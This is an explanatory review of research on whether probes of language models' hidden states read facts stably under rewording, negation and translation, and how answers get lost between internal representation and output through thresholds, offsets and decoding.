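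The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on correct labels for the altered text and P(True) was not. A probe not retrained on that text might have lost as much as P(True), or more. P(True) also measures the model's judgement of a finished statement, not its answer to a question.

The slopes are best used to rank conditions within one analysis, because their values mean little outside it. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and the neural network's slope on MMLU, a set of exam questions, is −1.76. Another analysis of what appears to be the same model, probe and question set gives a slope of −0.53.

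Larger models did not have steadier internal readings. Of the models Haller and colleagues compared with the neural-network probe, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, with a slope of −1.53, and Gemma-3 4B had the flattest, at −0.07. P(True) became slightly more robust as the Llama models grew, so at 70 billion parameters the internal reading seems to have lost its advantage and may have become the less robust of the two. Part of the decline could come from the probe. Larger models have longer hidden states, so the probe has more weights to fit from the same number of examples and is more likely to overfit.

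Haller and colleagues tested whether hidden states are steadier on questions the model gets right by keeping only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in a standard test. The AUC was higher on these questions throughout, but it fell at least as fast as on the full set. The slope for the neural network was −0.67 on the correct answers and −0.53 on the full set, and for P(True) it was −0.67 and −0.59. A correct answer to the standard wording is therefore no sign that the internal reading would survive a different wording.

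The subject also mattered. Statements about sociology and marketing stayed fairly easy to sort as true or false, while those about high-school world history started out easy but became much harder, perhaps because the sentences are long. Familiar text did not prevent this, since results also worsened quickly for some topics with low perplexity, such as US history.

Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than expected from the other alterations. For judging whether a model knows something, this drop may matter more than the one from typos, because a translated question has the same correct answer and people ask the same thing in different languages. Errors by the translation program could explain some of the drop.

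Haller and colleagues say that natural paraphrases would have been a better test but are difficult to produce reliably. Tests with typos and Yoda's word order show how a probe's reading holds up under extreme wording that few users will type, but not whether the probe would read the count of apples correctly for both "count the number of times" and "how many".

### When "not" reverses the answer

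Negation turns a true statement into a false one, so it is not a rewording, but it shows the difference between fixed and retrained probes more clearly than any other alteration. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025) tested probes that other researchers had built as small neural networks. Haller and colleagues report that these probes failed on negated versions of their own training data. But when Haller and colleagues trained the same type of probe on negated statements, its AUC was as high as before.

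A probe can fail on negated statements even if another probe, trained on them, does well. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on many pairs like "Paris is in France", labelled true, and "Paris is in Japan", labelled false. The probe could do well by detecting whether the city and country match. It would then wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true, because the city and country still match. A probe trained on negated statements could learn the opposite rule, that a match means the statement is false, and score just as well as the first probe did on statements without negation.

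Haller and colleagues conclude that the fixed probe is at fault and that the model's representations handle negation well. A retrained probe can indeed tell true negated statements from false ones. But the matching rule would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the model computes how "not" changes the truth of a sentence. For internal stability, the fixed probe's failure matters more. A reading that stays the same when someone inserts "not" is as suspect as one that still favours Canberra when the question is about Australia's largest city.

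### Five ways to ask about ten apples

The counting task that opened this discussion provides a small test with ordinary paraphrases. For each of the five phrasings, Venkatesh also applied Llama-3.2-3B's final scoring step to the hidden state just before layer 26 of 28 and took the highest-scoring number as the internal reading.

| Request | Model's answer | Number favoured by the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
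| "Count the number of times 'apple' appears in this list" | 14 | 10 |
| "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", followed by the list | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then "How many times does 'apple' appear?" | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences of 'apple' in this sequence" | 10 | 8 |
| "Count 'apple' in", followed by the list | 8 | 8 |

On this reading, the hidden state is no steadier than the answer. Each is correct under two of the five phrasings, though not the same two, so answer stability and internal stability would both be 0.4 if this reading were used in place of a fixed probe. Under the first phrasing, the state holds the correct number but the output is wrong, which is the pattern this discussion started from. Under the request to tally, the state favours 8 but the model correctly answers 10. Under the third and fifth phrasings, both are wrong, and there is no sign of a correct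 count that the model failed to express.

Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that a later computation keeps the count from reaching the output. The evidence that the model represents the count correctly comes from the trained probe, which was applied only to the original phrasing. The table suggests that this may not hold for the other phrasings.

The internal number in the table is cruder than a trained probe's reading. It shows only the highest-scoring number, so 10 may have been a close second to 8 under the three phrasings where the reading was wrong. It also depends heavily on the layer. Just before layer 11, the same method gives 17, 18, 18, 19 and 17 for the five phrasings, although the trained probe recovers the count almost exactly at that depth in the original phrasing. The count can evidently be present in a form that the final scoring step does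 not pick up. It is still unknown whether a fixed probe would read 10 under all five phrasings.

### How far a hidden state moves

A probe's reading depends on which probe the researcher chose, and the apple results show how much that choice can matter. Shi and colleagues avoid the choice by measuring how far the hidden state for a fact moves when the question changes. Their measure, latent state stability, starts from the state at the last token of the question, just before the model begins its answer. They convert these states to a common form so they can compare layers.

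For each fact, they collect four kinds of questions: paraphrases, changes of format, changes of context and translations. They average a fact's hidden states separately for each kind and use the state for the original question, v₀, as the reference.

Some of the movement has nothing to do with the fact. Translating every question into French might push all the states in the same direction simply because they are now French. To remove this shared shift, Shi and colleagues find a single map for each kind of change that rotates, rescales and moves the states so that they land as close as possible to their references. They fit the map on other facts and then apply it to the one they are testing. What remains is the fact's own movement, which they divide by β, the typical distance between two different facts of the same type, such as two capitals:

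drift = ‖A(v) − v₀‖ / β

Here v is the average state for one kind of change, A is the map, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. A drift of 1 means that the state for "Canberra" has moved as far as the distance that usually separates one capital from another. Shi and colleagues take the median drift over the four kinds of change and average it over the last quarter of the model's layers to get a single number, D. Then:

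latent state stability = 1 / (1 + D)

If the state never moves, D is 0 and the stability is 1. If it moves by the distance between two facts, the stability is 0.5.

Suppose the capitals are typically 10 units apart and, after the correction, the Canberra state has moved by 2 units for paraphrases, 4 for changes of format, 6 for added context and 20 for translations, at every layer that counts. Dividing by 10 gives drifts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. Their median, D, is 0.5, so the stability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The translations moved the state twice the typical distance between capitals, but the score would be the same if they had moved it by 7 units, because the median depends only on the two middle values.

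That makes the measure less strict than Sosa's or Williamson's safety condition. The median doesn't reflect a severe failure under just one kind of change, and averaging the states within each kind cancels out errors from individual wordings that go in opposite directions.

The measure also doesn't account for whether the state corresponds to the correct answer. On the mathematical problems, Gemma-3-1B's states were steadier than Qwen2.5-32B's, with a stability score of 0.684 compared with 0.565. But Gemma-3-1B got only 2.2% of the problems right, while Qwen2.5-32B got 75.6%.

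Shi and colleagues report that the shared shift accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement, leaving about 5% specific to the fact. A fixed probe reads the state without removing that shift, so the shift can change the probe's verdicts even when the latent state stability measure counts the fact as stable. A high latent state stability score therefore does not guarantee internal stability, which has to be measured separately.

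Shi and colleagues checked that the measure responds to meaning. They compared rewording a question with replacing its fact with another of the same type, such as a different country's capital. In the three models they tested, replacing the fact changed the score by 0.44 to 0.47. Rewording changed it by less, 0.12 to 0.27, though that is still far from zero.

### Whether steadier states go with steadier answers

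If the state behind an answer is steady, we would expect the answer to survive rewording. Shi and colleagues tested this on 16 models from four families, using EpiStableBench, their collection of reworded facts and mathematical problems. For each model, they kept only the items it answered correctly in the original wording. They calculated the stability score from three of the four kinds of change and measured accuracy on the fourth, such as translation, so that the same questions did not supply both the score and the accuracy it was supposed to predict.

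Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8% of the later questions correctly for items with high stability and 66.3% for items with low stability. The same pattern held for the other models and kinds of change reported. The gap was larger, 90.1% against 65.8%, for a related measure of whether facts of the same type keep the same arrangement relative to one another.

A steady hidden state is a modestly useful sign that the model will answer correctly. Models answered about five in six items correctly when the state was steady and about two in three when it was not. Some of this gap may come from how familiar a fact is, since a model that met a fact thousands of times in training could have both a steadier state for it and a more reliable answer. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether an answer would change, based on which model was answering, the type of fact and the kind of change to the prompt.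 Adding how far the hidden state drifted raised the classifier's AUC by only about 0.012.

They also tried to show that the states do some of the work. They took a reworded question, ran the model on it, and replaced the state at its last token with the state from the original question about the same fact. If the model then gave the correct answer, the replacement had carried it. For comparison, they pasted in the state for a different fact of the same type. The results depended on how deep in the model they made the swap:

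| Depth of the swap | Correct answers with the same fact's state | Correct answers with another fact's state |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50% to 75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the model computes its answer from the state at that token. Near the end, pasting in a state that leads to "Canberra" will almost always produce "Canberra". The middle row is more informative because the model still had a good deal of computing to do at that point, and pasting in the original state raised the share of correct answers by 30 points over the comparison. In the cases this corrected, the rewording had probably altered the state in a way that affected the answer, whereas in the Canberra case the state stays right and only the answer goes wrong.

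Larger or more accurate models did not reliably have steadier hidden states. From Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while latent state stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480. From OLMo-2-13B to OLMo-2-32B, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.5% while stability fell from 0.606 to 0.532. But stability does not always fall as models grow, since accuracy and stability both rose with the same step up in size in the Llama and Gemma families. Comparisons between models are also the least robust part of the study. When Shi and colleagues used the raw hidden states without converting them to the common form, the ranking of models by stability correlated only loosely with their main ranking (0.47). Rankings of individual facts changed much less (0.82).

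The opposite mismatch also occurred under some kinds of change, where accuracy hardly altered but the states moved noticeably. The steadiness of an answer may therefore not show whether the state behind it has moved or whether a probe can still read that state correctly. Translation lowered accuracy sharply and also moved the states a long way in several families, which fits what Haller and colleagues found when they translated statements for their probes.

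### Beliefs that hold up against other beliefs

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests the stability of a probe's reading by changing the training labels, without rewording any statements. Its framework, P-StaT, trains a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrains it after relabelling as true some statements that are neither true nor false, such as "Dostab is a scencer", which uses invented words. On word definitions, this relabelling caused 32.7% of the true test statements to lose their "true" verdict, compared with 4.1% when the relabelled statements came from well-known fiction. These figures measure how easily the probe's boundary moves, not whether its reading survives rewording.

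In the later *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examine how well a belief holds up against a model's other beliefs. They describe a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is still more fragile, because the model has not ruled out a claim that contradicts it.

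Their measure, graded belief stability, takes a statement P that the model believes and goes through the other statements that the model does not reject. For each of these, x, it asks how probable P is, given x. The stability of P is the share of such statements under which P stays above the threshold for belief:

graded stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of statements x)

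Suppose there are 200 other statements that a model does not reject. If its support for "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold t given each of 150 of these statements, the belief has a graded stability of 0.75.

All of these numbers come from probes. The first sorts each statement into true, false or neither, and the model counts as believing the statements that come out as true. The threshold t is the lowest "true" score among those statements. To estimate how probable P is given x, Dies and colleagues write a new sentence of the form "Given x, P", run the model on it, and apply a second probe to the hidden states. The values depend on these choices. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked statements similarly but put most scores close to 1.

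They applied this to twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. City locations were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. The strength of a model's support for a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models, even after allowing for how strongly each model supported them. Dies and colleagues point out that this overlap may come from the shared statements or the shared probing method rather than from how the models organise their beliefs.

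To test whether the stability measure predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had about the same probability but different stability. They asked the model to judge each statement true or false, then challenged its judgement three times, as a user who disagreed might. After each challenge, they recorded how far the probability of the model's first judgement had moved in either direction. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, it moved more on average for the less stable beliefs.

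The direction is consistent, but the effect is small and uncertain. The difference was typically between 1 and 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95% interval included zero for 24 of the 36 combinations. If stability made no difference, 30 or more of the 36 would go the same way only about once in 29,000 times, but that calculation assumes the combinations are independent, and they share statements and model families. The measure also counts any movement, so a model that became more confident in its first judgement after a challenge scores the same as one that began to abandon it.

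Graded stability differs from safety first in that it ignores whether a belief is true. If a model were certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and would keep that belief whatever else it accepted, its false belief would be perfectly stable. Dies and colleagues also note that a wrong judgement that resists all counterevidence is stable without being reliable. They describe the measure as a property of a system of beliefs and advise against treating it as a score to maximise.

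A belief can also be safe and have low graded stability. The woman who looks at her working kitchen clock believes, correctly, that it is noon. Suppose she has no opinion on whether her children reset the clock that morning. Given that they did, she would no longer be confident that it is noon, so that possibility counts against the stability of her belief. But the children were at school, and nothing like that could easily have happened. Her belief is safe because in every close case she looks at a clock that is right.

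Safety and graded stability also treat evidence differently. Safety keeps the basis of a belief fixed and varies the situation, while graded stability changes the basis by giving the model a further statement. Graded stability also counts every statement equally, including those about remote possibilities or unrelated to P, whereas safety considers only close cases. Rewording a question keeps the evidence the same and changes only incidental wording, so it is a better test than adding statements for judging whether a model could easily have been wrong. A high graded stability can't make up for a probe reading that changes with the phrasing.

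## Finding where the answer is lost

When a probe reads the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, a researcher who measures only those two can't tell what went wrong in between. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read what kind of outside help a user's request called for, such as looking up current information or changing a record. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes labelled 92.5% to 94.8% of requests correctly. When the models were given four worked examples and asked for the same labels, they labelled 54% to 69% correctly. Choo and colleagues did not record the models' scores for the possible labels. The information about the correct label may never have affected those scores, or it may have raised the correct label's score to just below the highest.

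### Three places to lose an answer

The steps are easiest to separate for yes-no questions. Here the output margin, m, is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", whichever is correct. The model computes it as a weighted sum of its last hidden state:

m = u · h

In this formula, h is the hidden state and u is the weights that produce the score for "yes" minus those that produce the score for "no". A model that has to pick one of the two words outputs "yes" when m is above zero and "no" when it is below.

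The answer can be lost at three points. True and false cases may differ in the hidden state, but not along the direction of u. The margin may be higher for true cases than for false ones but still be above zero for both. Or the model may give the right word the higher score and then write something else, as Qwen3-8B did in 113 replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, put a number on each of these losses by comparing four accuracies on the same items:

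A_state − A_written = (A_option − A_written) + (A_rule − A_option) + (A_state − A_rule)

A_written is the accuracy of the answers the model writes, and A_option is the accuracy of always taking the option with the highest score. A_rule is the accuracy of the best simple rule fitted to the options' scores, and A_state is the accuracy of a probe on the whole hidden state. From left to right, the brackets give the loss from writing the answer out, the loss from a poor decision rule, and the loss of information that never reaches the scores. They add up to the full gap because the middle terms cancel.

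### A model that always says yes

Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, although only half followed from the premises. Each false conclusion differs from a true one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model also answered yes to all 503 false conclusions in another set, which the researchers generated by fixed rules.

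The probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, and the output margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.887. Most of the information therefore reached the model's own scores. It had no effect on the answers because all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset. If the margins followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would fall below zero.

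They then replaced the threshold of zero with a fitted one. As with the probe, they tested it each time on a logical structure left out of the fitting. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 every time, so an answer counts as yes only when "yes" is more than about 19 times as probable as "no" (e^2.93 ≈ 19). Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold did equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

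No threshold on the margin could do much better than 81%. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 puts their averages about 1.7 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold, halfway between them, classifies about 80% of items correctly. The probe got 89.8% of the same items right, 39.8 points more than the model's answers did. The threshold accounts for 31.0 of those points, and information that the margin didn't carry accounts for the other 8.8.

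Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four of them, the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margin's AUC increased only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some items (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but mostly they shifted all the margins together. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. That is more than a threshold on the original margin could achieve, so the model probably did further work on the problem as it reasoned.

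### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers carry no information about the truth. Measuring the margin and the probe on the same items separates them:

| Regime | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better threshold on the margin |
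| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Only a method that reads the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | About as low as the margin's | Neither |

"Concealed" describes where the information can be found and doesn't imply that the model is lying. Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers mostly show miscalibration, with a little concealment. The probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin is small, but the probe stayed ahead in all 2,000 resamplings that Villuri and colleagues ran.

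They also gave the model a task it was likely to fail, because a test that always found a hidden answer would be uninformative. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. For example, an ant that goes 3 left, 2 up and 4 right ends at (1, 2). Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path of similar length, so the position alone could not reveal whether it was right. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500.

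Qwen3-0.6B again answered yes to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's 0.581, both close to chance. They call this result absent, though it shows only that a linear probe found almost nothing. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin captured about 43% of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with 83% on the logic task. The share of a hidden answer that reaches the output scores can therefore differ a lot between tasks, even within one small model.

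One result doesn't fit any row of the table. In some versions of the logic task, the model had to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B, a larger model in the same family, had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Moving the threshold couldn't fix this, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the model attaching the letters to the wrong meanings. A rule that could also reverse the sign of the margin would have recovered the answers.

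### What a rewording can shift

An offset gives one explanation of how an answer can change with the wording while most of the model's internal reading stays put. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of four cities is the capital of Australia, using three wordings, and records these invented margins:

| City | "Is it the capital?" | "Would you agree that it is the capital?" | "Is it really the capital?" |
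|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +1.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Sydney | −0.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Melbourne | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Perth | −2.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

Asking for agreement adds 1.5 to every margin, and adding "really" to the question subtracts 1.5. The cities stay in the same order, with Canberra first, so the AUC is 1 under all three wordings. But the model's answers change. With the plain wording, it gets all four cities right. When asked whether it would agree, it accepts Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. When asked whether each city is really the capital, it rejects all four. A threshold between 1.0 and 2.5 would correct the answers to the second wording, and one between −2.0 and −0.5 would correct the answers to the third.

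Villuri and colleagues looked for this pattern by varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. In the 90 configurations where the answer words had an ordinary meaning, like "yes" and "no", accuracy fell as the offset grew. The rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that a larger offset always went with lower accuracy.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic. When nearly all the margins lie on one side of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it must score about 50% on a balanced test. The more informative finding is that the spread in the margins' AUC across a model's configurations was only an eighth to a half of the spread in accuracy. Fitting a threshold for each configuration cut the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2, so most of that model's sensitivity to the prompt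 had come from the offset.

The AUC describes a whole set of items, so it can stay the same while individual items swap ranks. A steady AUC therefore doesn't show that the model's reading of any one question is steady.

Because the offset depends on the wording, a threshold fitted for one wording may not suit another. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold fitted to Qwen3-0.6B on one phrasing to another phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% where the offsets were similar but 63% to 75% where they differed by two standard deviations. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found something similar in twelve models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their correction subtracts from each option's log-probability its average over about a hundred questions. This raised the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9% on a set of yes-no reading questions but barely improved it on multiple-choice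 exam questions.

Bhatt and Ivanova also applied corrections calculated for one prompt format to another. Only 65 of 624 transfers kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. The formats differed in whether they included instructions and worked examples, a bigger change than a paraphrase. A transfer that kept 70% of the gain counted as a failure.

These corrections need a batch of questions in the same wording, with a known mix of right answers. Someone who asks only about Canberra sees margins of +1.0, +2.5 and −0.5, and can't tell whether the wording shifted every margin or only the one for Canberra.

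### Larger models and a different task

The accuracies that Villuri and colleagues report for two sizes of Qwen3, and those that Peng and Nuchged report for Phi-4-MM, a model that takes speech as input, give the following losses in percentage points:

| Model and task | Probe minus written answer | Lost in writing | Lost to the decision rule | Missing from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 39.8 | 0 | 31.0 | 8.8 |
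| Qwen3-4B, logic | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-MM, emotion in speech | 44.3 | 7.5 (both steps together) | | 36.8 |

Qwen3-4B loses very few answers because its margins were already centred close to zero. Qwen3-8B's margins were also well placed, but it lost answers in the last step. It was right 94.3% of the time when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", but only 84.8% of the time when it could answer freely.

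The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and please users doesn't seem to cause the offset in the smallest model. Before that training, Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4B model had almost none.

These results come from artificial tasks in English and from models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues also changed only the rule applied to the model's scores, and did not test whether altering the model's internal calculations would change its answers.

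The last row of the table is a reason not to generalise from the logic task. Phi-4-MM had to name one of four emotions in a recording, and it was right 27.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best rule that Peng and Nuchged fitted to its four scores reached 35.4%, and a probe on the hidden state reached 72.2%. Moving a threshold would have closed only a small part of the gap between the model and the probe. Across five systems and two sets of recordings, the models averaged 47.4% and the probes 75.2%. In all ten combinations, both the decision rule and the information missing from the scores lowered accuracy.

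A probe on the full hidden state has thousands of numbers to work with, while the rule has only the differences between four scores, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that extra freedom. Peng and Nuchged therefore also compared small sets of directions of equal size. They still found information about emotion outside the part of the state that feeds the four scores, and this held for speakers whose recordings they had not used to find it. But the model made little use of this information. When they replaced it with that from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion, the model's answer usually stayed the same.

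### Knowledge as ranking

The definition of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use doesn't depend on a threshold. For a question q, it is the share of answer pairs in which a correct answer a outscores a plausible wrong answer ã:

K(q) = (1 / N) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

N is the number of pairs, S is the method that scores the answers, and the bracket is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. By this definition, a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if K is 1 for every wording of the question. It has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher K, averaged over many facts, than any score computed from its output probabilities.

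One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for six answers:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
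| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By the probability that the model writes each answer, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, does better, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a miss. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But its highest score is only 0.465, so accepting only answers that score above 0.5 would have rejected all six. A correct ranking with the wrong threshold was also the problem with Qwen3-0.6B's answers.

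Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

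### Whether a threshold explains the 40% gap

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That may well be true of studies that compare a probe's accuracy with a model's written answers, and the gap Choo and colleagues found could be largely an offset. The conclusion is much harder to apply to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they had already compared the probe with an output margin.

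To calculate P(True), they asked the model to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect and used only the scores of those two letters. If m is the score for "A" minus the score for "B", then:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

This increases with m, so ranking answers by P(True) gives the same order as ranking them by the margin. K also compares only answers to the same question, so a shift that affects them all equally cancels out, as it did in the table of Australian cities. Therefore, no single offset, however large, could have produced the 40% gap.

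A shift that differs between answers would change their ranking. The probability of writing an answer can shift this way, since it falls for long or unusual names even when they are correct. This may be part of why P(True) did better than the other external scores in every combination.

The gap could still be smaller than 40%. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. P(True) came from a single prompt that used letters as answers. Villuri and colleagues showed that letters can damage the ranking itself, although their test used "B" for the favourable verdict, while Gekhman and colleagues used the more natural "A". The probe also had an advantage because it learned from 2,000 questions of the same four types, each with a right and a wrong answer marked, while the external scores had no training.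 On the other hand, a better probe would widen the gap.

The two studies also set different tasks. In the logic test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to judge a conclusion. To answer the Volvo question, it has to recall a fact from its training. In the logic test, the probe's relative lead over the margin was about 9% at 0.6 billion parameters and under 1% at 8 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14% to 57% that Gekhman and colleagues found, because AUC compares answers across questions and K compares answers to the same question. But together they suggest that a model's output scores capture its judgement of an argument better than its memory of a fact.

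### Answers that never come out

A yes-no threshold does even less to explain another of Gekhman and colleagues' findings. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every sample was wrong. When they added the correct answer by hand, the probe scored it above all the wrong answers in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where the model had produced nothing correct. Luck explains little of this, because a random ranking of the correct answer among 50 different wrong ones would put it first only about 2% of the time. The 9% falls to 7.2% when the count includes only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

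The missing answers limit how much a probe can improve accuracy in practice. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

A model chooses the first token of its answer from its whole vocabulary, so a correct answer has many competitors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish. Among answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two thirds of the errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when the token had ranked below the top thousand.

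Giving a model the correct first token can also hint at the answer, just as someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four of the models both the correct start and a wrong one, for questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely first tokens. The wrong start fit the same type of answer, and the model gave it about the same probability. The models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected if the correct start were only a hint. This modest preference rarely helped the models answer unaided, because they usually continued the wrong start they had chosen themselves even more confidently. Such an answer is lost because its start ranks too low among the possible ones, and there is no single number to adjust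 to fix this.

Other prompts may bring out some of these answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when they were given the passage that preceded each one in the source. When questioned directly, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The test was strict, since a model had to be right more than half the time on each of four versions of the question, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

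Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems to be available only in the hidden states. That would weaken the case for hidden knowledge more than the threshold does, because a score taken after a better prompt is still an external score. They didn't examine hidden states, so they can't say whether a probe would find the same facts that their prompts brought out.

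Training can also bring such answers out. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the correct answers it occasionally samples, can make a rare correct answer reliable. This works only if the model sometimes produces the correct answer, and Gekhman and colleagues found no correct answer in 1,000 attempts for more than half of their questions.

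## Whether the internal reading counts as a belief

The safety condition applies to beliefs, so a probe that reads "Canberra" under all ten wordings of a question bears on safety only if the state it reads is a belief. Being able to read information from a state doesn't settle whether it is one. For example, we can read a tree's age from its rings without supposing that the tree has a belief about its age.

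### Four requirements

Decision theorists usually infer a person's beliefs from the person's choices. Someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this method fails for a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

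Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's skill. Researchers test this on settled facts, but many other properties coincide with truth on those facts, such as being easy to verify online. This is probably why the accuracy of the probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements.

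A probe's readings are coherent if they fit together. A probe that reads strong belief in "Paris is in France" should read strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France", and its reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should be consistent with its readings for the two parts. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that gives both possibilities a probability of 0.7 isn't measuring a coherent belief. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs. One well-known method trains a probe to give coherent readings without any truth labels, but what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so the probe could be tracking that instead of what the model believes.

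Stability under rewording is part of coherence, since Herrmann and Levinstein require sentences with the same meaning to get the same reading. It doesn't cover all of coherence, because the ten rewordings of the Canberra question include no negations or combinations of statements. Internal stability also counts only correct readings, so it mixes coherence with accuracy.

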